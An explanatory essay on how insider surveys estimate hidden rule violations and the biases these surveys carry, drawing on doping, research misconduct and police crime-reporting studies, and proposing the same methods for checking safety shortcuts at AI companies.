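# Surveying insiders to estimate hidden rule violations, and the bias from who is on the list

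## What an insider survey measures and where its errors come from

In an insider survey, researchers ask people who work or compete in an institution, or recently did, about rules they broke or saw others break. They use the answers to estimate how common violations are, including undiscovered ones. Most experience with such surveys comes from doping in sport, and some comes from science, aviation and factory work. In principle, researchers could also survey the staff of AI companies, whose safety promises outsiders can seldom check.

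An insider survey estimates prevalence, the share of a defined group that committed (or witnessed) a violation in a stated period. A prevalence figure means little without the group and the period, since the share of employees who have ever falsified a record will exceed the share who did so last month, possibly by a lot.

### Why detected cases do not give the number committed

An institution's disciplinary records contain only the violations that somebody detected. Detection depends on whom inspectors check, when they check, and what their methods can find. Sport is a good example because sports bodies test so much. A prohibited substance may remain detectable for months or only for hours (de Hon, Kuipers and van Bottenburg, 2014, *Prevalence of Doping Use in Elite Sports*), and athletes who dope on purpose know that nobody will test them every day. Laboratories also improve, so they can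 later find violations that they could not detect at the time. In 2005 a French newspaper published new analyses of urine from the 1999 Tour de France, and 20 of the 67 samples showed signs of EPO, a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells.

American athletes in the sports with the highest risk rating typically give the most samples, according to *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*. The share of positive samples therefore describes a group that officials picked partly on suspicion, and it counts samples rather than people. It can also overstate doping, because the laboratory findings include athletes with medical exemptions, such as asthmatics. Figures collected by de Hon and colleagues show that the yearly number of doping tests rose from about 38,000 to about 270,000 between 1987 and 2013, while the share with a finding stayed between 0.96% and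 2.45%. The test results alone cannot show whether doping remained stable or rose while athletes learned to evade the tests.

At the 2011 World Championships in Athletics, 0.5% of the biological tests were positive, according to the University of Tübingen's *Doping study* (2017). *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) estimated from the athletes' own answers that 43.6% had doped in the preceding year. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) obtained 21.2% at the same championships with another question format. A survey estimate is therefore not necessarily right just because it is higher than the test result, since surveys also have several sources of error.

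### One invented laboratory, four errors

*Total survey error*, a passage from the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, divides survey errors into problems with whom the researcher talks to and problems with what the researcher learns from them. An invented example illustrates the difference.

Suppose 1,000 people worked at a testing laboratory during the past year, of whom 800 are still there and 200 have left. A rule requires a colleague to check every result before it goes out. During the year, 120 of the current staff and 80 of the former staff skipped this check at least once. That is 200 people in total, so the true prevalence is 20%.

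The target population is everyone the estimate should describe, here all 1,000. The sampling frame is the list or place from which the researcher draws respondents. Suppose the researcher uses the current staff directory, and all 800 people on it reply truthfully. Of these, 120, or 15%, report skipping the check. This estimate has coverage bias, which is the error that arises because people missing from the frame differ from those on it. If the leavers had skipped the check at the same rate as the staff, leaving them out would not have biased the estimate.

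If the researcher has a complete list of the 1,000, but half of the 200 violators and one in eight of the 800 others do not reply, the survey receives 800 replies, 100 of them from violators. The researcher reports 12.5% instead of the true 20%. This error is non-response bias, which arises when people on the list who do not reply differ from those who do. Krumpal (2011), in *Determinants of social desirability bias in sensitive surveys*, gives its size as the non-response rate multiplied by the difference between the two groups. In the laboratory, 20% did not reply, and half of them were violators, compared with 12.5% of those who replied. Multiplying 20% by the difference of 37.5 points gives 7.5 points, the amount by which the estimate is too low. The bias can also make the estimate too high, if people with a grievance about skipped checks are the most likely to reply.

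Measurement error is the gap between a respondent's true status and the recorded answer. If all 1,000 people reply but 80 of the 200 violators deny breaking the rule, the estimate falls to 12%. Krumpal models an answer as the sum of the true status, a systematic bias and a random error that averages zero, so the random error cancels out over many measurements but the bias does not. On a yes-or-no question, however, random mistakes can still bias the estimate. If every respondent is honest but one in twenty ticks the wrong box through haste, the count loses 10 violators and gains 40 innocent people, which raises the estimate to 23%. Such mistakes inflate the estimate more when violations are rarer. In a laboratory with no violators, the same error rate would produce an estimated prevalence of 5%.

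Finally, sampling error arises because the researcher asks only some of the people on the list. If the list were complete and everyone sampled answered honestly, a random sample of 100 people would give a result between about 13% and 27% 19 times out of 20. A sample of 400 would narrow that range to between 17% and 23%, and asking everyone would eliminate sampling error.

In practice, these errors occur together. Suppose the researcher surveys everyone in the staff directory, and violators fail to reply or deny violations at the same rates as before. Of the 120 violators on the list, 60 reply, and 24 of those deny breaking the rules. The survey therefore records 36 admissions among 655 replies, or 5.5%, about a quarter of the true figure. There is still no sampling error to report, because the researcher approached everyone in the directory.

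### What a larger sample can and cannot repair

The margin of error usually reported with a survey covers only sampling error, so a large survey can have a small margin of error and still be far off. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with an official count of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, a check that is rarely possible. One survey recruited Facebook users and collected about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by the polling firm Ipsos from a list of postal addresses, was off by about 4 points, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.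 Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey's April estimate of the national rate was no more accurate than an estimate from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

They explain the result with an identity:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of respondents, σ is the standard deviation of the true answers across the population, and ρ is the correlation between replying and having a given answer. A random sample with full response keeps ρ close to zero. In the laboratory with the silent violators, ρ is −0.375, the square root is 0.5 and σ is 0.4, which gives the same shortfall of 7.5 points.

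Under this identity, an insider survey can have a much smaller multiplier than the Facebook survey had. The Facebook survey reached roughly one American adult in a thousand each week, so the square-root multiplier was about 32, and a correlation of about 0.01 was enough to produce an error of 17 points. In an institution of 1,000 people, a researcher can reach most of them, and the multiplier can then fall below one. However, ρ may be larger, because people who have broken a rule have much stronger reasons to avoid a survey about it than people had to avoid one about vaccination, which was not much of a secret.

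The reply *Big data, big problems* (2021) accepted that big surveys are no panacea but objected that the framework leaves out errors other than sampling biases, and that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose. It put the effective size of the Facebook survey at thousands of responses a week or more for deciding where to send resources. The objection has some merit, because a survey that gets the level of violations wrong could still rank departments correctly, or show whether violations are rising, provided that its bias is similar across departments and over time. The vaccine surveys give only limited reassurance that bias is that stable. The Facebook survey's ranking of the states barely agreed with the official ranking in March and agreed much better in May, while its error in the national level grew from a few points in January to 17.

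### Two reasons to deny a violation

False denial has two causes, which call for different remedies. In *Sensitive questions in surveys*, Tourangeau and Yan describe respondents who edit their answers to avoid either embarrassment in front of an interviewer or repercussions from third parties.

The first motive is part of what survey researchers call social desirability, the tendency to claim conduct that others approve of and deny conduct they don't. The second is fear of exposure, that a truthful answer may reach somebody with the power to punish. Krumpal mentions job loss and prosecution among the possible consequences. A person can have either motive without the other. A retired technician can no longer be fired but may still be ashamed of having signed off unchecked results. An employee in a department where everyone skips the check and thinks the rule foolish may feel no shame but still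 worry that the personnel office will find out.

An on-screen form spares respondents some of the embarrassment of answering an interviewer, but it does little to reassure an employee who suspects that management will obtain the file. In one account described by Krumpal, the employee weighs how likely exposure seems and how serious the consequences would be. A researcher usually cannot influence the consequences, since the employer decides on dismissals, and can only try to reduce the perceived risk. Formats such as randomised response are designed to do this by letting a chance event known only to the respondent decide what he or she answers. Such protection cannot prevent all false denials, because some respondents may be protecting their own picture of themselves.

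Respondents with something to hide can also leave a question blank. In three waves of the German General Social Survey that Krumpal tabulates, between 21% and 26% of respondents didn't give their household income, while less than 0.5% withheld their age. Reluctance to answer can therefore cause both measurement error and non-response, and a researcher who makes a question harder to skip may get false denials instead of blanks.

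### Confidential and anonymous surveys

In a confidential survey, the researcher knows or could find out who gave which answers, and promises not to tell. A survey is anonymous only if nobody, including the researcher, can link an answer to a person. CMC's *Anonymous vs. Confidential*, a guidance note from an American college's research ethics board, classifies a study as confidential if it keeps a code linking names to answers, even if the code is locked away. It classifies all face-to-face interviews as confidential too. Leaving names off the form may not be enough to make a survey anonymous. The note gives the hypothetical example of a survey of the college's professors in which age band, sex, ethnicity and department together identify one woman. An institution with a few hundred insiders contains many people who could be identified this way.

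Anonymity reduces the fear of exposure more than a promise of confidentiality does, but it makes other errors harder to address. If nobody knows who replied, the researcher cannot easily confirm that a respondent ever worked at the institution or that nobody replied twice. The researcher must send reminders to everyone or to no one. The researcher also cannot compare respondents with non-respondents, by seniority or department for instance, which is the obvious way to look for non-response bias.

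One partial solution is to have respondents return an unmarked questionnaire and, separately, a postcard with an identifying number, so that the researcher can cross names off the reminder list without learning who gave which answers. Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, tested this in a randomised trial with 324 male American veterans who had applied for disability benefits. One group received a questionnaire with a visible code, a second had the code on the return envelope, which staff separated from the questionnaire on arrival, and a third used the postcard. The researchers expected more replies and more disclosure with each step towards anonymity. Response rates were 56%, 63% and 62%, differences that chance could easily produce. Reports of sexual abuse ranged from 13.6% to 33.3% across the groups and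 were highest in the envelope group, which had the intermediate level of anonymity.

With only 60 or 70 replies in each group, the trial cannot show that anonymity is useless. It is more valuable for Murdoch and colleagues' suggestion that privacy conditions may change who replies as well as how honestly they reply. When an anonymous survey finds more violations than a confidential one, violators may have answered more honestly, or more of them may have replied. Either would bring the estimate closer to the truth. But anonymity may also attract violators out of proportion to everybody else, which would make the estimate too high. Without information about the people who didn't reply, a researcher cannot tell which of these has happened.

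### The order of the work

Each error enters at a different point, so the tasks have a natural order. The researcher first decides what counts as a violation and whose conduct to ask about, then lists the insiders, including those who have left if possible. The next step is to choose the format of the questions and decide how to protect employees who fear retaliation. After collecting the answers, the researcher checks them against other evidence and corrects, as far as the data allow, for people the survey missed. The same sequence applies at an AI company, where the violation of interest would be a safety shortcut, meaning a departure from a safety step that the company has promised publicly, must take by law or has set in its own rules.

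## Deciding what counts as a violation and whose conduct to ask about

How a researcher turns an institution's rules into questions can greatly change the estimated prevalence of violations. The World Anti-Doping Code, the rulebook that most international sports share, holds athletes responsible for a prohibited substance in their bodies whether or not they meant to take it. It also forbids evading a test and trafficking in drugs. The surveys at the 2011 athletics championships asked only whether athletes had "knowingly violated" the rules during the previous year by taking a banned substance or using a banned method. Petróczi and colleagues acknowledge that this is narrower than the Code but defend it as the part that matters most for a survey of athletes' behaviour. An athlete who unwittingly took a contaminated supplement should answer no, even though a laboratory could report a violation.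 Survey results and test results would therefore differ somewhat even if every athlete told the truth.

### How the definition sets the answer

Asking only about knowing breaches makes sense, because nobody can report a breach they are unaware of, but the answers then depend on how well respondents know the rule. For a doctoral thesis, *Portals to Prohibited Performance Enhancing Drugs*, James (2017) surveyed 513 members of sports clubs in Britain and Ireland and estimated that a little over half had taken herbal supplements meant to boost hormones. Shops sell these legally, but some are on the list of prohibited substances. A club member who took one of those without having read the list would truthfully deny knowingly doping. A researcher can avoid this problem by naming the products and asking who took them, so that the researcher rather than the respondent decides what counts as a breach.

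Describing the act instead of naming the offence tends to raise the reported rate. Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, pooled surveys that asked scientists about misconduct. When the questions covered fabricating, falsifying, altering or modifying data, 1.97% of scientists admitted doing so at least once. Among the surveys that used the words "fabrication" or "falsification", the figure was 1.06%. Scientists were also more willing to admit modifying results to improve the outcome than reporting results they knew to be untrue. Fanelli infers that many did not think of the data they had "improved" as false, and that some of them were right. A survey with milder wording therefore counts people who would not accept the label, along with some who did nothing wrong.

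The researcher must also decide whether to count only breaches of a written rule or also departures from good practice. Psychologists use the term "questionable research practices" for conduct that few rules forbid outright but that makes false findings more likely, such as deciding whether to exclude observations after seeing how doing so changes the result. A survey of American psychologists published in 2012 asked about ten practices, and Fox, Honeycutt and Jussim (2022) reproduce its admission rates in *Better Understanding the Population Size and Stigmatization of Psychologists*. In the group that answered without any special incentive, 63.4% said they had at some time failed to report all of a study's dependent measures (the outcomes it recorded), while 0.6% said they had falsified data. The same survey can therefore show that misconduct is very rare or that most psychologists have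 committed it, depending on which practices the researcher counts.

Adding items to a list of practices raises the share of people who admit to at least one. In a Dutch national survey, *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, 6,813 researchers answered questions about the previous three years. None of the 11 questionable practices had a prevalence above 17.5%, but 51.3% of respondents frequently engaged in at least one of them. The estimated prevalence was 4.3% for fabrication and 4.2% for falsification.

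The period a survey asks about also matters. Fox and colleagues estimated that about 18% of American psychologists had used at least one of nine questionable practices in the past 12 months. In the 2012 survey, which set no time limit, more than 90% of those who finished the questionnaire admitted at least one of ten. The shorter period surely explains some of this difference, but other factors may have contributed. Fox and colleagues asked a single question covering all nine practices, whereas the earlier survey asked about each practice separately. Only 9% of the psychologists they invited completed the survey. They also collected their answers in 2017, after psychologists had publicly argued about these practices for several years, which may have changed both what people did and what they would admit.

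Asking about a longer period can only raise the figure for a given group, but published figures for longer periods aren't consistently higher. Petróczi and colleagues tabulate doping surveys that all used question formats that hide individual answers. Lifetime estimates for elite athletes run from 0% to 26.7%, and estimates for the past year or season run from 0% to 57.1%. Differences between the athletes and between the methods must therefore outweigh the difference in period, so a reader can't make two such surveys comparable just by allowing for the time they cover.

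Even the choice of answer options can change the result. In a follow-up to the 2012 survey, 133 people at a conference of behavioural researchers answered questions about 25 questionable practices. Those who could answer only yes or no admitted to an average of 3.8 practices, while those who could choose between "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" and "frequently" admitted to 6.0. Apparently some people who had done something once or twice did not think that was enough to answer yes.

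### Rewarding honest answers about one's own conduct

Asking "did you break this rule?" is a direct way to estimate the share of people who broke it, but it relies on violators to incriminate themselves. In the 2012 survey, researchers tried to reward honest answers. They emailed 5,964 psychologists at major American universities and received 2,155 anonymous responses (36%). For each practice, respondents said whether they had engaged in it, then estimated what percentage of other psychologists had and what percentage of those would admit it.

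The incentive used a scoring method called the Bayesian truth serum, which gives a high score to answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Suppose everyone predicts that 20% will say yes, and 30% do. Each yes then scores the logarithm of 30/20, about 0.41, and each no scores the logarithm of 70/80, about −0.13. Another part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The method depends on people's tendency to treat their own conduct as evidence about other people's. In *Comfort in big numbers*, a survey of 124 British sports science students and student athletes, those who used doping guessed on average that 35% of others did so, while non-users guessed 15%. A violator will therefore tend to think that the group underestimates how common violations are, and that yes is likely to be more common than predicted. Somebody who kept the rule will tend to think the same about no. Telling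 the truth is then the best strategy, provided that the others also tell the truth.

Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not pay respondents according to their scores. Instead, they promised the incentive group a donation to a charity of each respondent's choice, with a larger donation for more truthful answers, and told the control group only that they would donate. The incentive group did not see the formula but received a link to an article about it. The experiment therefore tested a request for honesty together with a belief that dishonesty would cost a charity money, and the researchers say they could not separate the two.

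Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% in the control group to 1.7% with the incentive, but that difference could be due to chance. Only two of the ten practices showed a clear increase. Admissions of stopping data collection early because the desired result had appeared rose from 15.6% to 22.5%, and admissions of presenting an unexpected finding as predicted rose from 27.0% to 35.0%. The incentive generally had more effect on practices that respondents found harder to defend, as one would expect if people had been hiding them. However, this pattern was considerably weaker when the question about falsification was excluded.

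The researchers also calculated higher estimates from the guesses about colleagues. If 2% admit a practice and respondents think that only one violator in five would admit it, the implied prevalence is 10%. The researchers averaged the admission rate, the guessed prevalence and the implied prevalence, which gave 9% for falsification, compared with the 1.7% who admitted it. The 9% deserves much less confidence than the 1.7%, because nothing in the survey shows that psychologists can judge how often their colleagues falsify data, let alone how many of them would admit it.

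Critics have focused on how the questions were worded. Fiedler and Schwarz, whose work Fox and colleagues summarise, reworded them and surveyed German psychologists. The prevalence of omitting dependent measures was below 10%, compared with 63.4% in the American survey. But they also defined prevalence differently, accounting for how often people repeat a practice as well as how many have ever used it, so the wording alone cannot explain the whole difference. An Italian replication that stayed closer to the original found 47.9%.

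The objection to the wording is a good one, because the original item asked about failing to report all of a study's dependent measures, and the researchers themselves concede that this can be appropriate, for instance when two measures of the same thing show the same pattern. Respondents who admitted the practice rated their own conduct 1.84 on average, on a scale from 0 (not defensible) to 2 (defensible). They may have been making excuses or correctly describing a harmless decision. When psychologists in a follow-up survey rated the ten practices in general, whether or not they had used them, the averages in each subfield fell between about 0.5 and 0.7, which suggests that excuses played some part. Still, a yes to the original item does not show whether the omission was harmless. Asking about leaving out a measure because its result was unfavourable would have come much closer to the conduct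 that worried the researchers.

Later estimates of prevalence vary. *Scientific Misconduct in Psychology*, a systematic review, found 16 studies with prevalence estimates and attributed the variation among them to differences in methods and scope. *How Many Psychologists Use Questionable Research Practices?*, an earlier version of the work by Fox and colleagues, gives estimates of up to 24.4% for use in the past year.

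### Asking what respondents saw colleagues do

Respondents can report a colleague's violation without incriminating themselves. Across 12 surveys that Fanelli pooled, 14.12% of scientists said they knew of a colleague who had fabricated, falsified or modified data (95% confidence interval 9.91% to 19.72%). Across seven pooled surveys, 1.97% admitted doing so themselves (95% confidence interval 0.86% to 4.45%).

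The sevenfold gap could arise even if everyone answered honestly. If 2% of scientists had falsified data and a different seven colleagues knew about each one, 14% of scientists would truthfully report knowing of a case. Because the two questions measure different things, dividing one answer by the other does not give the share of violators who lie.

Witnesses can also be wrong about what they saw. They often see the act without knowing whether it was intentional, which is what separates falsification from an honest mistake. Fanelli suggests that scientists may judge their colleagues too severely and themselves too leniently, and cites a study in which 24% of the cases respondents had observed did not meet the US federal definition of research misconduct. Some samples, such as attendees of a conference on research policies and quality assurance, may also contain unusually many people with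 a reason to report.

Asking both questions is still useful because their trends can be compared. Over the years that Fanelli's surveys cover, admissions of one's own misconduct declined but reports about colleagues did not. If misconduct had become rarer, reports about colleagues should eventually have fallen too. Fanelli suspects that scientists instead became less willing to admit it. This evidence is weak because there were only seven surveys of respondents' own conduct. Still, a researcher who had asked only about that would have seen an apparent improvement and had no reason to doubt it.

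Fanelli also points out that several respondents may report the same incident. One of the pooled surveys avoided much of this duplication by asking only one researcher in each department what they had seen there in the past three years. Of these respondents, 5.2% had seen fabrication or falsification, the lowest result among the surveys about colleagues. This figure is probably too low, since no single researcher knows about everything that happens in a department.

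### Counting events instead of witnesses

Many people may report the same breach, so the share of staff who saw one can't be used to count breaches. Suppose 200 people work at an institution, and all answer honestly when asked whether they saw a breach during the past year. If 30 of them say yes, 15% of the staff are witnesses, whether they all saw the same breach or each saw a different one. The number of people who broke the rule can vary too, because one person may have committed all 30 breaches.

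| What happened among 200 staff | Share who violated | Share who witnessed | Number of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person committed one breach, seen by 30 colleagues | 0.5% | 15% | 1 |
| One person committed 30 breaches, each seen by a different colleague | 0.5% | 15% | 30 |
| Thirty people committed one breach each, each seen by a different colleague | 15% | 15% | 30 |

An employer deciding how many people need retraining would want the share of employees who committed a violation. Someone estimating how many unchecked results were released would want the number of violations. The share of employees who witnessed a violation may matter for morale, but it isn't enough to determine either of the other two quantities.

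A multiplicity estimator converts witness reports into a number of events. It gives each report a weight of one divided by the number of people who could have reported that event:

estimated events = (N/n) × Σ (1/k)

N is the number of people on the list, n is the number the researcher sampled at random, and k is the number of people on the list who could have reported the event. The sum runs over all reports, so a respondent who saw three breaches contributes three terms. If all 200 people answer, N/n is one. The single breach with 30 witnesses then produces 30 reports worth 1/30 each, which add up to one event. The 30 breaches with one witness each produce 30 reports worth one each. The researcher doesn't need to work out which reports describe the same event, because the weights allow for the overlap.

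The method requires a value of k for every reported event, and usually only the witnesses can supply it, by saying how many others were present or found out. Their mistakes carry through to the estimate. If the 30 witnesses to a breach each think that only ten people saw it, their reports add up to three events instead of one. If they give the right number but half of them do not recognise what they saw as a breach, the estimate falls to half an event. The number k must also count only people on the list the researcher sampled from. If ten of the 30 witnesses have since left the institution and the list contains only current staff, the correct weight is 1/20.

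The survey misses breaches that nobody witnessed, however many people answer. The researcher can include them by also asking respondents about their own conduct and counting the violator among the people who could report the event, but then the estimate again depends on violators' honesty. Small samples also make the estimate imprecise. Suppose the researcher asks 20 of the 200 staff, and 30 breaches had one witness each. On average, three of those witnesses will be in the sample, and each of their reports counts as ten events. If the sample happens to include two or four witnesses instead, the estimate becomes 20 or 40.

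### Asking how many acquaintances broke the rule

Network scale-up estimates the size of a hidden group from the number of its members whom respondents know. Bernard and colleagues proposed it in 1991, and epidemiologists have used it for groups at high risk of HIV. If a respondent knows 200 people and two of them are alcohol users, the best guess from that answer alone is that 1% of the population are, to take the example in *Estimating the prevalence alcohol use disorder and relapse risks in Kermanshah Province*. With many respondents, the calculation is

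e = t × (m/c)

where e is the size of the hidden group, t the size of the whole population, m the average number of hidden-group members whom a respondent knows, and c the average number of people whom a respondent knows in total. Unlike the witness question, this counts people, and dividing by the number of acquaintances allows for the fact that many respondents may know the same violator.

Few people can say how many acquaintances they have, but researchers can estimate the number by asking how many people respondents know in groups of known size. *Application of Network Scale Up Method in the Estimation of Population Size* describes this procedure. For example, a company might have 1,000 staff, 100 of whom work in its legal, finance and press departments. If respondents know 12 of those 100 on average, they presumably know about 12% of the company, or 120 people. If they also know an average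 of six colleagues who skipped a required check, the estimate is 6/120, or 5% of the staff. This estimate depends on how the survey defines knowing someone. Fox and colleagues required that both people recognise each other by face or name, that the respondent could contact the other person, and that they had been in contact within the past two years.

The formula assumes that personal networks resemble the population on average, as *Improving the Network Scale-Up Estimator* explains. Violators who keep to themselves will appear in too few networks. The formula also assumes that respondents know about their acquaintances' hidden conduct, a condition *Estimating the Sizes of Populations at High Risk for HIV* states explicitly. This is a demanding assumption for secret violations. If only a quarter of a violator's acquaintances know about the skipped checks, the true figure in the imagined company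 is 20% rather than 5%. Fox and colleagues asked psychologists who admitted questionable practices further questions about their networks, and such answers can help correct the estimate. But people who confess in a survey may also be more open with their colleagues than those who don't, which would make a correction based on their answers too small.

James and colleagues tried network scale-up in the survey of British and Irish sports club members, alongside two formats that hide individual answers. Petróczi and colleagues report four estimates of doping in the past 12 months from the same respondents. The single sample count, in which respondents say only how many statements in a list are true, gave 12.8%. The unrelated question model, in which chance decides whether a respondent answers the sensitive question or a harmless one, gave 55.4%. Network scale-up gave 3.9% when respondents counted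 acquaintances they knew to be doping and 21.4% when they counted those they suspected. The abstract in James's thesis has somewhat different figures: 19.8% for the single sample count, 58.4% for the unrelated question model, and 19.3% for known and suspected users combined. In both versions the unrelated question model produced by far the highest estimate of doping, although it agreed closely with the single sample count on legal supplement use.

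James argues that the network result supports the single sample count and that some respondents' strategic answers inflated the other format. That may be right, but most of the network estimate consists of suspicions. When James asked the same people to guess how common doping was, their average guess was 13.8% for their own sport, which they knew best, and about twice that, 26.1%, for all sports. A count of suspected users may include similar guesswork about individual acquaintances. The 3.9% for known users is easier to interpret, as a lower limit, provided that respondents were right about the people they counted and that dopers were as likely as anyone else to be among their acquaintances.

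## Listing the insiders: current staff, former staff or both

The researcher needs a list of people to ask. The staff directory is usually the easiest to get, but it omits everyone who has left. How much this matters depends partly on the period the survey covers. At an institution of constant size where 12% of the staff leave each year, only about 2% of the people who worked there in the past two months have left, compared with more than a third of those who worked there in the past five years.

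### How to calculate coverage bias

Let m be the share of the target population that is missing from the sampling frame. The true prevalence is then an average of the rates in the two groups:

true prevalence = (1 − m) × rate among those covered + m × rate among those missing

Even if everyone on the list replies and tells the truth, the survey produces only the rate among those covered. Subtracting the true prevalence from that rate gives the error:

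coverage bias = m × (rate among those covered − rate among those missing)

The bias is therefore small when the missing group is tiny, however unusual its members are.

Suppose an institution has 800 current and 400 former staff, and a researcher wants to know how many of these 1,200 people witnessed a violation. If 10% of current staff and 25% of former staff did, the total is 180 people, or 15%. A survey of current staff alone misses a third of the population and gives an estimate of 10%, a bias of 1/3 × (10 − 25) = −5 percentage points. A survey of former staff alone misses two thirds and gives 25%, a bias of 2/3 × (25 − 10) = +10 points.

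These figures assume that every witness is willing to report what they saw. Suppose instead that 50% of the witnesses among current staff and 80% of those among former staff report it.

| | Current staff | Former staff | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Witnessed a violation | 80 (10%) | 100 (25%) | 180 (15%) |
| Report it in the survey | 40 (5%) | 80 (20%) | 120 (10%) |

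A survey of everybody now gives 10%, even though its list is complete. Adding the former staff removed the coverage bias, but not the bias from witnesses who stay silent.

The researcher sees only the bottom row, where former staff report violations at four times the rate of current staff. The gap is fourfold because former staff were 2.5 times as likely to have witnessed a violation and 1.6 times as likely to report one they had witnessed, but the researcher cannot work out this split from the answers. The survey would also produce 5% and 20% if everyone were honest and those were the true rates, in which case the overall prevalence would be 10%. It would produce the same figures if 25% of each group had witnessed a violation, and a fifth of the current witnesses and four fifths of the former ones reported it, in which case the overall prevalence would be 25%.

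An incident that the institution has already confirmed may help to separate candour from the true rate. If 20 current and 20 former staff are known to have been present, and 10 of the current staff and 16 of the former staff report it in the survey, that suggests candour of 50% and 80%. Dividing the reported 5% and 20% by those figures gives the true 10% and 25%. However, people are probably more open about an incident that everyone knows of than about a secret one. If so, the calculation overstates their candour about secret incidents, and the corrected rates are too low.

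### Who leaves and who stays

People who object to a practice sometimes resign over it. Each resignation moves a witness from the current staff to the former staff, so a survey of current staff underestimates how common violations are and a survey of former staff overestimates it. The objectors may also have been the most likely to recognise a skipped check as a breach, so those who remain may report less of what they see.

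Dismissals have a similar effect on surveys that ask about respondents' own conduct, because an institution that dismisses the violators it catches lowers the violation rate among its current staff. Witness reports are less affected, since colleagues who saw the violation usually keep their jobs. The institution knows how many people it dismissed, so the researcher can add them back. Violators who leave before anybody catches them are harder to account for.

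Selective exit can also distort comparisons within a list. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* reports that the athletes who reported doping averaged 26.4 years old, compared with 28.1 for the others. The paper notes that drug use in general rises into young adulthood and then declines. But if athletes who dope are caught or retire sooner than others, fewer of them will still be on the list at 30, and the same age difference could appear even if nobody gave up doping.

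Breaking a rule can also help someone's career. If employees who skip checks finish more work and win promotion, while careful colleagues fall behind and leave, violators will be overrepresented among current staff and underrepresented among former staff. A survey of current staff would then overestimate the prevalence of violations. Lists of successful people carry the same risk. *A retrospective 30-year follow-up study of former Swedish-elite male athletes* (2013) used the national top-ten rankings from 1960 to 1979 in wrestling, two kinds of weightlifting and the throwing events. At least 20% of the 683 men who answered admitted having used anabolic steroids. Old rankings are useful for such a survey because they include athletes regardless of how or when they left the sport, although researchers can only reach those who are still alive and traceable. But if steroids helped men into the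 top ten, steroid use was less common among all Swedish men in these sports at the time than among those on the lists.

The chance of witnessing a violation also depends on how long a person worked at the institution. Suppose every employee has a 2% chance of witnessing a violation in any month. Someone who worked there for all of the past year has a 21.5% chance of seeing at least one, while someone who left after three months has a 6% chance. Leavers would then report fewer violations than current staff despite working under the same conditions. The researcher can allow for this by asking how many months each person worked there during that year.

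### What former staff will say and what they remember

Former staff should be more candid than current staff because their employer can no longer dismiss them. Eterno, Verma and Silverman relied on this when they studied the New York City Police Department, which did not let outsiders inspect its crime reports. *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (2014) describes their anonymous email survey of retired officers, who they argue had far less to fear than serving officers. They mention Adrian Schoolcraft and other whistleblowers who suffered for what they revealed. The argument is plausible, but they surveyed no serving officers, so the study cannot show how much more candid retired officers are.

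Some former staff hold grievances, which may make them keener to reply and more likely to exaggerate. Either effect will make a survey of former staff overestimate violations. The New York list may have had the opposite problem. It was a police department database on which retirees could register voluntarily to receive information and to help in emergencies, and officers who had fallen out with the department seem unlikely to have signed up. Of 4,069 retirees with working addresses, 1,962 responded. The Marron Institute's *Is the NYPD Juking Its Stats?* raised the question of how these self-selected respondents differed from retired officers as a whole. Eterno and his colleagues had compared the respondents' rank, sex and race with what they knew about the department and found similar patterns. This offers some reassurance about who responded, but it doesn't show how they felt about their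 former employer.

Other former staff have reasons to keep quiet. Some have signed exit agreements that forbid criticism, as some employees of AI companies have, and others still own shares that would lose value in a scandal. People who stay in the same field may need a reference from their old employer. These pressures lower the number of violations that former staff report, and could cancel the advantage of having left. Anonymity may persuade someone who fears being sued, but it won't reassure a shareholder who fears the survey's results.

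Memory also fades. NASA tested recall periods of 30, 60 and 90 days for its National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), a telephone survey that asked American pilots about safety incidents. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), pilots asked about longer periods reported more events in total but at a lower rate, and were less confident in their answers' accuracy. If memory weakens noticeably within three months, a person who left an institution five years ago has probably forgotten a good deal, though serious incidents should be easier to remember than routine lapses. People can also mistakenly place an old event inside the period the question covers, which raises the figure.

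Finally, former staff describe the institution as it was when they worked there. Their answers understate the current rate of violations if violations have become more common since they left, and overstate it if the institution has reformed. The New York survey shows how hard it is to read a trend from such answers. Eterno and his colleagues asked whether officers had personal knowledge of crime reports being changed to make the figures look better. Among officers who retired between 1981 and 1993, 30.3% said yes, compared with 34.5% of those who retired between 1994 and 2001 and 55.5% of those who retired between 2002 and 2012. The researchers attribute the rise largely to Compstat, a system introduced in 1994 that held commanders accountable for the crime figures in their precincts, and to the way the department later used it.

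However, officers who retired in 1994 or later were told to answer only about the years from 1994 on. An officer who retired in 1998 was therefore describing about four years, and one who retired in 2007 about thirteen. If officers had a constant 5% chance each year of learning about an altered report, 19% of the 1998 retirees and 49% of the 2007 retirees would have said yes. The increase between the two later groups could therefore have arisen without any change in police conduct. The comparison with the earliest group is more reliable, because those officers could draw on their whole careers and still reported less. But by 2012 they had been retired for at least 18 years and may have forgotten more. Officers also rated the pressure to downgrade serious crimes on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average rose from 3.77 in the earliest group to 4.16 in the middle one and 5.63 in the latest. A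 longer period of service would not obviously raise this rating, so it is better evidence that something changed.

Surveys of retired athletes can cover even longer periods. Researchers in North Carolina sent a health questionnaire to all 3,683 living members of the National Football League (NFL) retired players' association, according to Newswise's *Steroids linked to musculoskeletal injuries in retired NFL players*. Of these, 2,552 (69%) replied. *Self-reported anabolic-androgenic steroids use and musculoskeletal injuries* (2009) reports that 9.1% had used anabolic steroids during their professional careers. The figure was 16.3% for offensive linemen and 14.8% for defensive linemen, whose positions require great size and strength.

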